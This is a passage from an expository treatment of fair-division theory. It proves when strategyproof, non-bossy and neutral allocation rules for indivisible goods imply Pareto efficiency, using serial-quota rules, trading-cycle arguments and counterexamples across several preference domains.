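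Let yᵢ be the good that agent i ranks highest among those she would gain. Since she prefers Bᵢ and her preferences are lexicographic, she ranks yᵢ above every good she would lose.

Let each of these agents i point to the current holder of yᵢ, who exists because f gives out every good. The holder is someone else, because i does not have yᵢ yet. She would lose yᵢ in the move to B, so her bundle changes too, and she also points to someone. As in the one-good proof, following the links eventually leads back to an agent already visited, which gives a cycle of at least two agents.

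Babaioff and Manaker Morag draw the arrows the other way, from the holder of a good to the agent who wants it, so each agent has exactly one incoming arrow. She may have several outgoing arrows, since several agents may want goods she holds. On the cycle she gives a good to only one of them, and the others wait.

Each member of the cycle receives yᵢ and gives up a good that she would also lose in the move to B. She ranks yᵢ above all such goods, so she gains from the trade, and the cycle is strictly improving. The other half of the proof has already excluded such cycles, so f is Pareto efficient.

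In the example, let B be the exchange of whole bundles, which gives {c, d} to agent 1 and {a, b} to agent 2. Of the two goods it would gain, agent 1 prefers c, so it points to agent 2, who holds c. Agent 2 likewise prefers b and points to agent 1. This cycle exchanges b for c, leaving agent 1 with {a, c} and agent 2 with {b, d}. Both would also like to exchange a for d, which would complete the exchange of whole bundles.

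Hosseini and colleagues give a simpler version of the pointing argument in a footnote. If no agent has her favourite good and each points to the agent who holds it, the pointing must form a cycle, and the agents in that cycle can all gain by trading. So in an efficient allocation, at least one agent has her favourite good. Setting that good aside and repeating the argument shows that agents could reach any efficient allocation by picking one good at a time in a suitable order. For instance, the agents in the example reach ({c, d}, {a, b}) if they pick in the order 1, 2, 1, 2.

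### Why whole bundles will not do

The proof looks for a smaller trade inside the improvement. Renaming whole bundles, so that Aᵢ becomes Bᵢ for every agent, would be more direct, but one obstacle is that Aᵢ and Bᵢ may differ in size. Suppose agent 1 holds {a} and ranks b ≻ a ≻ c, while agent 2 holds {b, c} and ranks a ≻ b ≻ c. Both would gain by exchanging bundles, but a renaming replaces each good with exactly one good, so it cannot turn {a} into {b, c}. The pointing argument instead gives the exchange of a for b. Agent 1 would prefer to get c as well, but the proof requires only that she gain.

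Even bundles of equal size can cause trouble. Suppose the agents hold {a, b} and {c, d} as before but have the rankings

- agent 1: c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d
- agent 2: a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b.

Both agents would again gain by exchanging bundles, since each would get her favourite. But no lexicographic report for agent 1 can serve as ≻* in a proof that renames whole bundles.

Such a report would have to rank d below both a and b. Otherwise {a, d} or {b, d} would move above {a, b}, and monotonicity would no longer guarantee that the rule selects A. When agent 1 later returns to this report from the renamed one, she holds {c, d}, and the report ranks {a, c} and {b, c} above {c, d}. For monotonicity to apply, the renamed report must also rank {a, c} and {b, c} above {c, d}, so it must rank a and b above d. But the renaming turns c and d into a and b, and it turns either a or b into d. The original report would therefore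 have to rank d above a or b, which contradicts the requirement that d be below both.

A smaller trade removes the difficulty. Agent 1 points to agent 2 for c, agent 2 points to agent 1 for a, and they exchange only those two goods. Also exchanging b for d would make both of them worse off, and they would have accepted it only because it came with the exchange of a for c.

In general, considering only small trades misses some improvements. *Efficiency, Sequenceability and Deal-Optimality in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2018) defines a family of efficiency conditions by the number of agents in a cycle and the number of goods each may hand over, and notes that limiting either number weakens the condition. Lexicographic preferences are an exception because one good can outweigh all the goods ranked below it. *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (2024) calls a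 preference conditionally lexicographic if, whatever the agent already holds, any set of further goods contains one that she would rather add than all the others in the set together. It indicates that if even one agent has a monotone preference without this property, there can be an inefficient allocation that no single-good cycle improves.

The difference also affects how hard it is to check whether an allocation is efficient. In *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences*, Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016) give a test for lexicographic preferences whose running time grows linearly with the size of the problem. For additive values, they prove that the same question is coNP-complete even if each agent holds just two goods, so probably no method is fast in every case.

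### Goods that nobody holds

Only the pointing argument in the proof requires the rule to give out every good. If the good an agent wants most is in nobody's bundle, she has no one to point to. For instance, the rule that gives nobody anything is inefficient, but it leaves no trading cycles.

A rule that holds goods back can still satisfy the weaker efficiency condition in Hosseini and Larson's theorem. The three properties imply this condition too, by a small extension of the proof. Suppose f selects A, and B is an improvement that hands out the same number of goods. At least one agent must lose a good, because otherwise B would hand out more goods than A. The pointers starting from that agent either lead into a cycle, in which case the earlier contradiction applies, or end at an agent whose best gain is a spare good.

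In that case the trade is a chain. The agent at the end takes the spare good and gives one of her own goods to the agent before her. Each agent in between passes one of her own goods back in the same way, and the agent at the start gives up one of the goods she would lose in B, which becomes spare. As in the one-good proof, the renaming can close the chain into a cycle by giving the originally spare good the name of the newly spare one. Every agent in the chain ranks the good she receives above the one she gives, so the constructed reports and both uses of monotonicity work as before.

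The efficiency premise in Hosseini and Larson's theorem is therefore unnecessary even for rules that do not give out everything.

### From efficiency to a fixed order and quotas

Many different rules are efficient. Under lexicographic preferences, for example, the outcome is efficient whether the agents pick goods in the order 1, 2, 1, 2 or 1, 1, 2, 2. Babaioff and Manaker Morag then prove that the rules with all three properties are exactly the serial-quota rules, in which each agent makes all their picks in a single turn. They adapt Hatfield's argument, which begins with profiles at which all agents report the same ranking.

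At such a profile, each agent must receive a block of consecutive goods in the common ranking. Suppose instead that two agents both report a ≻ b ≻ c, and that the rule gives a and c to agent 1 and b to agent 2. The table shows the consequences.

| Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 reports | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | abc | {a, c}, {b} | Supposition |
| acb | acb | {a, b}, {c} | Neutrality, with b and c renamed |
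| bac | acb | {a, b}, {c} | Monotonicity |
| bac | abc | {a, b}, {c} | Strategyproofness and efficiency |

In the last row, agent 2's ranking changes from acb to abc. She cannot get a, because an agent who truly ranks acb and receives only c would then gain by reporting abc. She cannot get b either, because agent 1 would then have a and prefer b, while agent 2 would prefer a, making the outcome inefficient. She must get c, since she could otherwise gain by reporting acb, so she receives only c.

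Agent 2 reports abc in both the first and last rows. If agent 1 also ranks a ≻ b ≻ c, she gets {a, c} by telling the truth and {a, b} by reporting bac, which contradicts strategyproofness. With more agents and goods, the proof uses reports in which every agent puts her other goods first, and then follows the same steps. The inefficiency it excludes is always an exchange of one good for another, so the result about single-good cycles would be enough here.

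The picking order 1, 2, 1 produces the outcomes in the first two rows but not the one in the third. If agent 1 reports bac, she picks b first, agent 2 takes a, and agent 1 gets {b, c}. She has lost a by reversing the order of her own two goods. Chernulich and Yenmez use a weaker kind of monotonicity that does not cover such reversals. It requires the outcome to stay fixed only if an agent's own goods rise in her ranking, and when two of them change places, one falls. The neutral rules that satisfy this condition and give out every good are the draft rules, in which agents pick one good at a time in any fixed sequence, including 1, 2, 1. Strategyproofness is therefore the condition that requires each agent to make all her picks at once.

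Hosseini and Larson (2015), in *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems*, had already argued that a rule cannot be strategyproof, non-bossy and efficient if an agent picks both before and after someone else. Their proof that equal reports lead to blocks uses the same idea. It treats an outcome such as {a, c} for agent 1 and {b} for agent 2 as the result of picks in the order 1, 2, 1, and then finds a profitable lie. The proof has a gap, because an arbitrary rule need not work by picks. The argument in the table avoids this gap because it does not assume that goods are assigned by picks.

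Once the bundles are blocks, we can read the order of the agents and their quotas from the allocation at one common ranking. The agent with the top block chooses first, and the size of her block is her quota. The agent with the next block chooses second, and so on. As in the one-good proof, neutrality makes the order and the quotas the same for every common ranking. With three agents and four goods, there are 81 ways to give out all the goods, and in 39 of them each agent's bundle is a block or empty. So 39 rules have the three properties and give out every good.

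To extend the result to all other profiles, let the agents choose in this order and up to these quotas, and list the goods as they are taken. In an example from Hosseini and Larson, agents 1, 2 and 3 choose in that order with quotas 1, 2 and 1, and their rankings are

- agent 1: a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d
- agent 2: c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d
- agent 3: a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b.

Agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes c and b, and agent 3 gets d. If all three reported a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d, the rule would assign these same bundles as consecutive blocks of that ranking. Each agent then switches from this common ranking to her own. Any bundle that she ranks above hers either contains a good that someone took before her turn, or contains her whole bundle and more, because she took the best goods available. Both kinds of bundle are also above hers in the common ranking. For instance, agent 2 prefers {a, c} to {b, c}, and {a, c} is also higher in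 the common ranking because a comes first. By monotonicity the outcome does not change, so the rule agrees with the serial-quota rule at every profile.

We still need to show that serial-quota rules are efficient here, even though an agent with a quota of one would like more goods. Hosseini and Larson prove this by cases, but there is a shorter proof. Suppose the agents have chosen, and let B be an allocation that makes nobody worse off. The agent who chose first has the goods she ranks highest, up to her quota. Under lexicographic preferences, every bundle she prefers to hers contains all of those goods, so she must keep them in B. The agent who chose second has the best of the remaining goods, and B cannot give her anything the first agent keeps, so she must keep her goods too. The same reasoning applies to each later agent. If the rule has given out every good, B must therefore be the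 same allocation, which means the outcome is efficient. This holds for any quotas, even if the first agent picks one good and the last receives a hundred.

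## Several goods with other preferences: where the implication fails

When agents have additive preferences, the implication fails even with two agents and three goods. Suppose agent 1 picks one good, agent 2 gets the other two, and the agents value the goods as follows.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Agent 1 takes a, which she values at 11, and agent 2 gets b and c, which she values at 3 together. If they swapped bundles, agent 1's value would rise to 19 and agent 2's to 10. The outcome is therefore inefficient, but the rule is a serial-quota rule with quotas of one and two, so it is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral, and it gives out every good. Babaioff and Manaker Morag use the same example with slightly different numbers.

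The half of the lexicographic proof that excludes strictly improving single-good trading cycles still works here. The outcome leaves no such cycle, because both agents like a best and agent 1 will not give it up for any one good. The other half fails because agent 1 accepts the exchange even though she values b, the best good she would gain, less than a. She wants b and c together, and renaming the goods cannot turn one good into two.

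Both agents gain from the exchange only if they share a favourite good, agent 1 prefers the other two goods together to it, and agent 2 prefers it to the other two together. Only 12 of the 144 profiles of additive preferences over three goods meet these conditions, and the rule is efficient at all the others.

Suppose we modify the rule so that the agents exchange bundles whenever both reports favour it. The modified rule is efficient for the reported preferences, neutral, and non-bossy because there are only two agents, but agent 1 can now gain by lying. Suppose agent 2's values for a, b and c are 2, 10 and 1. If agent 1 tells the truth, she takes a and agent 2 refuses to exchange, so agent 1 gets goods worth 11 to her. If she instead reports values of 10, 11 and 9, she takes b, agent 2 gives her a and c for it, and she ends up with goods worth 20.

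### The same rules on every larger domain

Every other repair that keeps the three properties produces another serial-quota rule. As mentioned earlier, Theorem 1 of Babaioff and Manaker Morag shows that these rules are the only ones with the three properties on any domain of strict, monotone preferences that is closed under renaming and contains the lexicographic ones. The additive, responsive and monotone domains qualify. So do many classes that economists use, such as submodular preferences, under which a good adds less value the more the agent already has.

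The same rules therefore have the three properties on all these domains, and only their efficiency varies. With three agents and four goods, for instance, the same 39 partition rules, and no others, have the three properties under both lexicographic and additive preferences. If the implication fails on one of these domains, it also fails on larger ones, because a serial-quota rule keeps the three properties when the domain grows and is still inefficient at any profile where it was inefficient before.

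The proof starts from the lexicographic case. Let f be a partition rule with the three properties on a larger domain. At profiles where all reports are lexicographic, f must follow some serial-quota rule, with a fixed order and fixed quotas. The rest of the proof shows that f follows the same rule at all other profiles.

First, the number of goods each agent receives is the same at every profile. To see this, suppose f selects A at some profile, and let every agent switch to a lexicographic report that ranks the goods in her bundle in A first. By monotonicity, f still selects A. Since all reports are now lexicographic, the bundles in A must have the sizes that the quotas prescribe.

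### Strong desire and control

To show that the first agent always gets her favourite bundle of the right size, Babaioff and Manaker Morag adapt two notions that Amanatidis and colleagues introduced for two agents with additive values. An agent strongly desires a set S if one more good from S is always worth more to her than everything outside S. In symbols, for all sets T and U with T ⊊ U ⊆ S,

U ≻ T ∪ (M \ S).

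A lexicographic agent with the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c strongly desires {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. Agent 1 in the counterexample ranks single goods the same way but does not strongly desire {a}, because she values b and c together more than a. She does strongly desire {a, b}, because she values a and b each more than c.

An agent controls S if she gets all of S whenever she strongly desires it, whatever the others report. By the Control Lemma, agent i controls S if she gets all of it in at least one profile where every agent strongly desires S.

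The proof turns both kinds of profile into lexicographic ones. In the first kind, everyone strongly desires S and agent i gets it. Each agent then switches to a lexicographic preference that ranks the goods in S first, then the other goods in her bundle, then the rest. This puts agent i's own bundle at the top of her ranking. The other agents hold nothing from S, and since they strongly desire it, they already preferred every bundle containing a good from S to their own. So the switch moves no new bundle above any agent's own, and the outcome stays the same. Since all agents now have lexicographic preferences that rank S first, and agent i gets all of S, she must choose first, with a quota of at least |S|.

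Next, take any profile at which agent i strongly desires S. Let the others switch to lexicographic reports that rank the goods in their own bundles first. Let agent i switch to one that starts with the goods in S that she holds, followed by the rest of S, her other goods, and then everything else. Because she strongly desires S, her new report, like theirs, moves no bundle above the one she holds, so the outcome stays the same. At the new reports she receives all of S, because she chooses first, S fills the top places in her report, and her quota covers it. Since the outcome did not change, she already had all of S at the original profile.

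The first agent therefore controls every set up to the size of her quota. If she got a bundle she liked less than her favourite of that size, she could get the favourite by claiming to desire it strongly, so f would not be strategyproof. Once she has taken her favourite, the rule that divides the remaining goods among the remaining agents also has the three properties, so the argument repeats with one agent fewer.

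With three or more agents, the Control Lemma needs all three properties. Babaioff and Manaker Morag show that it needs neutrality by giving a rule that singles out two goods, a and b. Agent 1 picks any one good except a. If she picks b, agent 2 picks one good next and agent 3 gets the rest. Otherwise, agent 3 picks one good next and agent 2 gets the rest. Suppose everyone has lexicographic preferences and ranks a first. Agent 2 gets a if agent 1 ranks b second, and agent 3 gets a otherwise. So neither agent 2 nor agent 3 controls {a}, although each gets it at a profile where everyone strongly desires it.

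Another way to finish the proof uses neither strong desire nor control. With the agents numbered in choosing order, let C be the allocation that the serial-quota rule selects at the true profile. Suppose the agents before k get their parts of C under f. If they switch to lexicographic reports with these goods on top, the outcome stays the same. Agent k gets as many of the remaining goods as her quota allows. If she got a bundle other than Cₖ, she would prefer Cₖ, because it is her favourite bundle of that size among the remaining goods.

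Now let agent k report a lexicographic preference with Cₖ on top, and let each later agent report a lexicographic preference with whatever she then gets on top. By monotonicity, the later agents' switches do not change the outcome. All reports are now lexicographic, so agent k gets Cₖ, and her lie alone must have secured it. This contradicts strategyproofness, so agent k already gets Cₖ with her original report, and the same argument applies to the next agent.

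### Leftover goods and numerical reports

A rule that holds goods back becomes a partition rule if the leftovers go to a dummy agent. The enlarged rule still has the three properties, so it is a serial-quota rule for n + 1 agents. The dummy must choose last, because her report has no effect, whereas an agent who chose earlier could change her bundle by changing her report. Removing her leaves the original rule, which is therefore a serial-quota rule with quotas that sum to less than m. This step requires a theorem for any number of agents, so the two-agent theorem of Amanatidis and colleagues would not have been enough.

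The theorem also holds when agents report numerical values and not just rankings of bundles. A strategyproof and non-bossy rule cannot use the extra information to find exchanges like the one in the counterexample. Values of 11, 10 and 9 for a, b and c rank all bundles in the same order as values of 20, 11 and 10, but exchanging a for b and c gains an agent 8 with the first set of values and only 1 with the second. If she received different bundles under the two reports, she would prefer the same one in both cases. In one case she would have to lie to get it, which strategyproofness rules out. Her bundle is therefore the same under both reports, and by non-bossiness so are the other agents' bundles.

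If some valuations contain ties, the theorem still determines what the rule does at every profile without them.

### Improvements that keep bundle sizes

The Pareto improvement in the counterexample changes how many goods agents have, and every Pareto improvement on the outcome of a serial-quota rule must do so. Suppose B were a Pareto improvement on such an outcome, A, in which each agent had as many goods as in A. The agent who chose first has her favourite bundle of the size she is allowed, so she must keep it in B. The agent who chose next has her favourite bundle of her allowed size from the remaining goods, so she must keep hers too, and so on. Then B equals A and is no improvement. Chernulich and Yenmez note this for additive utilities and credit it to earlier work.

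The argument applies to any strict preferences. In any Pareto improvement, the first agent in the choosing order whose bundle changes must get more goods than her quota. If the rule gives out every good, some later agent must then get fewer goods than before without being worse off. An improvement is therefore possible only if one agent prefers a larger bundle that lacks some of the goods she chose, and another would accept a smaller bundle.

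Together with Theorem 1, this gives a sufficient condition for efficiency. On any domain that the theorem covers, every partition rule with the three properties is efficient if each allocation of all the goods that has a Pareto improvement also has a size-preserving one. The lexicographic domain meets this condition because every improvement contains a single-good trading cycle.

The criterion also covers conditionally lexicographic preferences. Under these, one good in any set of additions outweighs all the others together, but which good that is may depend on what the agent already holds. The photographer who prefers a novel to a tripod until she has a camera can have such preferences. In that case, she prefers the camera to the other two goods together, even though having it changes how she ranks them.

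Suppose a move from A to B improves such an agent's bundle. Given the goods she keeps, one of the goods she would gain or lose outweighs all the others. She must gain that good, because otherwise she would prefer her old bundle. She points to the agent who holds it in A. As before, the pointers lead to a cycle, and each agent in the cycle is better off receiving the good she points to in exchange for any one of the goods she would lose in B. This trade leaves the size of every bundle unchanged, so the three properties imply efficiency here too.

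With three goods, the implication fails on every domain covered by Theorem 1 that is larger than the conditionally lexicographic domain. An agent whose preference is not conditionally lexicographic prefers the other two goods to her favourite one. Suppose she chooses first with a quota of one, and the other two goods go to an agent with lexicographic preferences and the same favourite. Both would gain by exchanging bundles, so the allocation is not Pareto efficient. The implication can therefore hold when goods are complements, but it fails when agents may prefer several lesser goods to the best one.

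### When more goods are always better

A sports fan who wants above all to attend as many matches as possible has quantity-monotonic preferences over tickets. Theorem 1 does not apply, because the quantity-monotonic domain contains no lexicographic preferences when there are three or more goods. But there is a direct proof, which is simpler than the lexicographic one.

Let f be a partition rule with the three properties on the domain of all strict quantity-monotonic preferences. Suppose f selects A at some profile where B is a Pareto improvement. No agent has fewer goods in B than in A, because they would then be worse off, and A leaves no goods unallocated, so each agent has equally many goods in A and B. Some renaming π of the goods therefore turns each Aᵢ into Bᵢ.

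Now construct a report for each agent. She ranks larger bundles above smaller ones, as she must. Among bundles the size of her own, she ranks Bᵢ first, Aᵢ second and the rest in any order. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the same bundle, she ranks it first. For example, if agent 1 holds {a, b} and would receive {c, d}, her constructed report ranks the six pairs of goods

{c, d}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d}.

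We write ≻* for the profile of constructed reports. The rest of the proof follows the proof for one good per agent, with bundles in place of single goods.

1. The constructed report ranks only larger bundles and possibly Bᵢ above Aᵢ. All of these were already above it, so f selects A at ≻* by monotonicity.
2. By neutrality, f selects B when every agent applies π to her constructed report.
3. When the agents return to ≻*, only larger bundles rank above Bᵢ. These are above Bᵢ in every quantity-monotonic report, so f selects B at ≻* as well.

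This is a contradiction, so f is efficient. Pápai had proved that the efficient rules with the three properties on this domain are exactly the serial-quota rules that give out every good. The direct proof shows that her theorem still holds if efficiency is replaced by the weaker premise that the rule gives out every good. Adding the dummy agent then extends the characterization to rules that leave some goods unallocated.

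### Why additive preferences need the detour

The constructed report above treats {c, d} and {a, b} as if they were single goods, which no additive preference can do. Suppose an agent with additive preferences prefers {b₁, b₂} to {a₁, a₂}. Since the b's are worth more in total, the more valuable b must be worth more than the less valuable a. Replacing that a with that b gives a mixed pair that she also prefers to {a₁, a₂}. So {a₁, a₂} can never come directly after {b₁, b₂} at the top of her ranking of pairs.

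Suppose, for example, that agent 1 holds a and b, agent 2 holds c and d, and their values are as follows.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Exchanging bundles would raise agent 1's value from 11 to 12 and agent 2's from 10 to 11. No exchange of one good for one good helps both, because c is the only good agent 1 would accept and agent 2 values it most. The single-good cycle argument therefore does not apply, because there is no cycle of goods to rename.

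Renaming whole bundles fails too. Any report that ranks {c, d} above {a, b} also ranks some mixed pair above {a, b}, and the mixed pairs that cause this problem differ before and after the renaming. Agent 1 ranks single goods c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d, as in the earlier lexicographic example where renaming whole bundles failed. That argument uses only comparisons between bundles that differ by one good, so it also rules out every additive report.

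Yet no rule with the three properties can select this allocation. If each agent has a quota of two, whoever chooses first takes a and c, which both agents value most. The proof of Theorem 1 shows this by first determining what the rule does at lexicographic profiles, then using monotonicity and strategyproofness to extend the result to additive ones. So on the additive domain, no allocation selected by such a rule can be improved while each agent keeps the same number of goods, even by exchanging several goods at once. The implication fails there only because some improvements change how many goods each agent receives.

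### Which quotas are efficient

Some serial-quota rules are efficient even on the domain of all monotone preferences. Pápai proved that a rule with the three properties is efficient there exactly when it allocates every good and gives each agent after the first a quota of zero or one. For example, if three agents share ten goods and each must get at least one, the quotas must be 8, 1 and 1.

These quotas are enough because no allocation can improve on the outcome of such a rule. An agent with one good would be worse off with none, so an improvement cannot give the first agent more goods than her quota. She already has her favourite bundle of at most that size, so she keeps it. The remaining goods are just enough to give one to each agent who had one. An improvement would therefore have to leave every agent with the same number of goods as before, and no such improvement exists.

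If any agent after the first has a quota of two or more, the outcome can again be inefficient, even if all preferences are additive. Suppose agent j has such a quota and chooses after agent i, who also has a positive quota. Choose disjoint bundles that match the agents' quotas, with a in i's bundle and b and c in j's. Let every agent value the goods in her own bundle most, except that j values a above everything else put together. Each agent gets the bundle chosen for her, because i takes a before j's turn. If i values a at 11, b at 10 and c at 9, both agents gain when i gives a to j for b and c.

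The condition on quotas is therefore the same for additive, responsive and all monotone preferences. Of the 39 partition rules for three agents and four goods, 15 satisfy it. With only two goods, every partition rule with the three properties satisfies it, so the implication first fails at three goods. The condition also prevents anyone from receiving more goods than the agent who chooses first, so requiring efficiency reduces fairness.

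### Theorems with weaker notions of efficiency

Two related theorems seem to give a more favourable answer, because they use a different definition of efficiency. Hatfield (2009), in *Strategy-proof, efficient, and nonbossy quota allocations*, studies agents with responsive preferences who must all receive the same fixed number of goods. He calls an allocation efficient if no other allocation with those bundle sizes improves on it. If two agents each receive two of four goods, he does not count an exchange of one good for two as an improvement, because it would leave one agent with three goods and the other with one.

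Hatfield assumes efficiency and proves that strategyproof, non-bossy rules are then sequential dictatorships, in which earlier choices can determine who chooses next. If the rule is also neutral, the order is fixed in advance. Theorem 1 makes the efficiency assumption unnecessary in the neutral case, because strategyproofness, non-bossiness and neutrality imply a serial-quota rule, and serial-quota rules never leave a size-preserving improvement. Without neutrality the assumption is needed, since a constant rule is strategyproof and non-bossy but can be inefficient.

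Chernulich and Yenmez use only rankings of single goods. They say that one bundle dominates another if each good in the second can be matched with its own good in the first that the agent likes at least as much. With strict rankings, this means that the first bundle is worth at least as much under all positive additive values consistent with the ranking. They call a rule strategyproof if the bundle an agent gets by reporting truthfully dominates every bundle she could get by lying. They call an allocation efficient if no other allocation gives each agent either the same bundle or one that dominates it.

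Their Proposition 8, published in November 2026, states that the serial-quota rules are exactly the rules that are strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral and give out every good. The proof first shows that, under a strategyproof and non-bossy rule, the outcome stays the same when agents only move the goods they receive up in their rankings. If the rule is also neutral and gives out every good, it must be a draft rule. As under Round Robin, an agent can sometimes gain by lying if someone else picks between two of her turns, so each agent must make all her picks in a row.

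All these rules are efficient in Chernulich and Yenmez's sense, including the one in the counterexample. A smaller bundle can never dominate a larger one, so no exchange that leaves an agent with fewer goods counts as an improvement. Some exchanges that make both agents better off do not count even when bundle sizes stay the same. In one of their examples, two agents who both rank a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d pick in the order 1, 2, 2, 1, which gives {a, d} to agent 1 and {b, c} to agent 2. The draft is efficient in their sense because the ranking does not determine which pair is better. But if the values of a, b, c and d are 4, 3, 2 and 0.5 for agent 1 and 100, 3, 2 and 1 for agent 2, exchanging bundles would raise agent 1 from 4.5 to 5 and agent 2 from 5 to 101.

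Proposition 8 also assumes more about incentives than the lexicographic theorem does. If the bundle an agent gets by reporting truthfully dominates every bundle she could get by misreporting, she also prefers it lexicographically. A rule that is strategyproof in Chernulich and Yenmez's sense is therefore strategyproof for lexicographic agents, but the converse need not hold. Proposition 8 thus follows from Babaioff and Manaker Morag's result for lexicographic preferences, although its own proof is different. The proposition gives no reason to expect Pareto efficiency when agents care about how much better one good is than another.

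### The domains compared

The table gives the answer for each domain when there are at least two agents and three goods. Except with one good per agent, the answers are for rules that give out every good.

| Preferences | Do the three properties imply efficiency? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One good per agent, all strict rankings | Yes | Renaming along a trading cycle gives a contradiction |
| Lexicographic | Yes | Every improvement contains a single-good trading cycle |
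| Conditionally lexicographic | Yes | Every improvement contains a single-good trading cycle |
| Quantity-monotonic | Yes | Every improvement preserves sizes, and agents can rank whole bundles like single goods |
| Additive | No, unless every quota after the first is 0 or 1 | One agent may want two goods for one while another wants one for two |
| Responsive | No, with the same exception | The domain contains the additive preferences |
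| All monotone | No, with the same exception | The domain contains the additive preferences |
| Rankings of single goods, with bundles compared good by good | Yes, but only in Chernulich and Yenmez's weaker sense | Exchanges that leave an agent with fewer goods do not count as improvements |

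## What can replace neutrality

In several common allocation problems, no rule can be neutral or neutrality does not make sense, so economists use other assumptions instead. Some of these still guarantee that every strategyproof and non-bossy rule is efficient, but others do so only when agents can report enough different preferences.

### Where neutrality cannot be imposed

When each agent gets one good, the only domain of strict rankings that is closed under renaming is the domain of all rankings. This excludes many natural restrictions, such as to single-peaked rankings. Suppose flats a, b and c are on the first, second and third floors. An agent's ranking is single-peaked if, of any two flats on the same side of her favourite floor, she prefers the nearer one. Four of the six rankings are single-peaked: abc, bac, bca and cba. Exchanging the names b and c turns abc into acb, which is not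 single-peaked.

We could require neutrality only for renamings that keep every ranking single-peaked. The only such renaming, apart from the one that changes nothing, exchanges a and c. Even together with strategyproofness and non-bossiness, this requirement is too weak to imply efficiency. Suppose agent 1 always gets b, agent 2 gets whichever of a and c she prefers, and agent 3 gets the other. The rule is strategyproof and non-bossy, and exchanging a and c in the reports exchanges them in the outcome. But if agent 1 reports abc and agent 2 reports bac, agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets a, and both would rather swap.

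Ties in preferences can also make neutrality impossible. If each agent gets one good and none is left over, two identical flats are enough. Swapping the flats' names leaves every report unchanged, so the rule must produce the same allocation, but neutrality would require the two agents who receive the flats to swap them.

Renaming types of flat instead of individual flats helps only if there are equally many flats of each type. Suppose five agents are to receive three flats of one type and two of another. Swapping the two types would turn a feasible allocation into one that needs three flats of the type that has only two.

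### Assuming full range

One of the efficiency proofs for single goods used neutrality only to show that the rule's range contains every feasible allocation. We can instead assume this directly. This assumption is called citizen sovereignty. Pápai proved in *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* that a rule for allocating bundles is strategyproof and non-bossy and satisfies citizen sovereignty if and only if it is a sequential dictatorship, in which earlier agents' bundles determine who chooses next.

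Agents in this model may report any strict ranking of all bundles (Kratz 2014, *Overlapping Multiple Assignments*). An agent may prefer receiving nothing to receiving a good she dislikes, and the rule may leave goods unallocated. On this domain, strategyproofness and non-bossiness together are equivalent to group strategyproofness, and a group strategyproof rule with full range is efficient. Conversely, an efficient rule has full range, because any allocation is the only efficient one when every agent ranks her part of it first. Pápai's earlier version of the theorem, in *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Assignments*, accordingly assumes efficiency instead of citizen sovereignty and yields the same rules.

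It is more surprising that only dictatorships remain, because when each agent gets one good, rules that let agents own and trade goods can also be efficient and group strategyproof. A small example shows why ownership fails with bundles. Suppose two agents both like {a, b} best, but an efficient, strategyproof and non-bossy rule gives a to agent 1 and b to agent 2. The table shows their reports changing step by step, with bundles listed from best to worst and ∅ meaning nothing.

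| | Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 reports | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab, a, ∅, b | ab, b, ∅, a | a | b |
| 2 | ab, a, ∅, b | ab, a, b, ∅ | a | b |
| 3 | ab, b, a, ∅ | ab, a, b, ∅ | b | a |
| 4 | ab, b, ∅, a | ab, a, b, ∅ | b | a |
| 5 | ab, b, ∅, a | ab, b, ∅, a | ? | ? |

Row 1 follows from monotonicity, since each agent ranks only {a, b} above her own bundle. In row 2, strategyproofness leaves agent 2 with a or b. If she got a, agent 1 would have nothing or b, which agent 1 likes less than nothing, and giving both goods to agent 2 would be an improvement. So agent 2 gets b, and by non-bossiness agent 1 keeps a. In row 3, strategyproofness leaves agent 1 with a or b. If she got a, agent 2 would keep b and both would want to swap. So agent 1 gets b, and efficiency gives a to agent 2. Row 4 follows from monotonicity.

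In row 5, neither agent will accept a alone, and whoever has b would like a as well, so efficiency requires that one agent get both goods. If agent 1 gets them, she could have gained in row 1 by submitting her row 5 report. If agent 2 gets them, she could have gained in row 4 by submitting hers. Both cases contradict strategyproofness, so whenever both agents want everything, one of them must get everything. Mackin and Xia use a similar series of reports in their study of goods in categories.

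When agents can receive bundles of goods, neither full range nor neutrality implies the other. The rule that gives nobody anything is neutral but lacks full range, and a sequential dictatorship whose order depends on who takes a particular painting has full range but isn't neutral.

When preferences are monotone, no strategyproof and non-bossy rule for two or more agents can have full range. If one did, it would give everything to agent 1 at some profile. She would then have her best possible bundle, and the others would have their worst. A strategyproof and non-bossy rule changes its allocation only if some agent's new report moves another bundle above the one she receives. That can't happen here, because no bundle can move above agent 1's and every other bundle is already above the empty ones. The rule would therefore give agent 1 everything at every profile, so its range would contain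 only one allocation.

Neutrality is a weaker condition. If a neutral rule selects an allocation, renaming the goods can produce every other allocation that gives each agent the same number of goods, but no others. Under additive preferences, neutrality can therefore help to exclude improvements that preserve these numbers, but not exchanges of one good for two.

### Breaking ties between agents

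When each agent gets one good, two agents with the same ranking cannot both get the good they prefer. *Breaking Ties among Equals* replaces neutrality with conditions on which of the two the rule favours. Under pairwise tie-breaking, which agent it favours may depend on the other agents' reports, but not on the ranking the two share.

For strategyproof and non-bossy rules, this condition excludes inefficient swaps by a short argument. Suppose agent 1 has a and agent 2 has b, but each prefers the other's good. Let agent 1 report b first and a second, let agent 2 report a first and b second, and let both rank the remaining goods in the same order. By monotonicity, the outcome does not change. We can now make their reports identical in two ways:

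- If agent 1 moves a to the top, both agents rank a first. The outcome stays the same, so the rule favours agent 1.
- If agent 2 moves b to the top instead, both agents rank b first. The outcome again stays the same, so the rule favours agent 2.

The other agents' reports are the same in both cases, so the rule violates pairwise tie-breaking.

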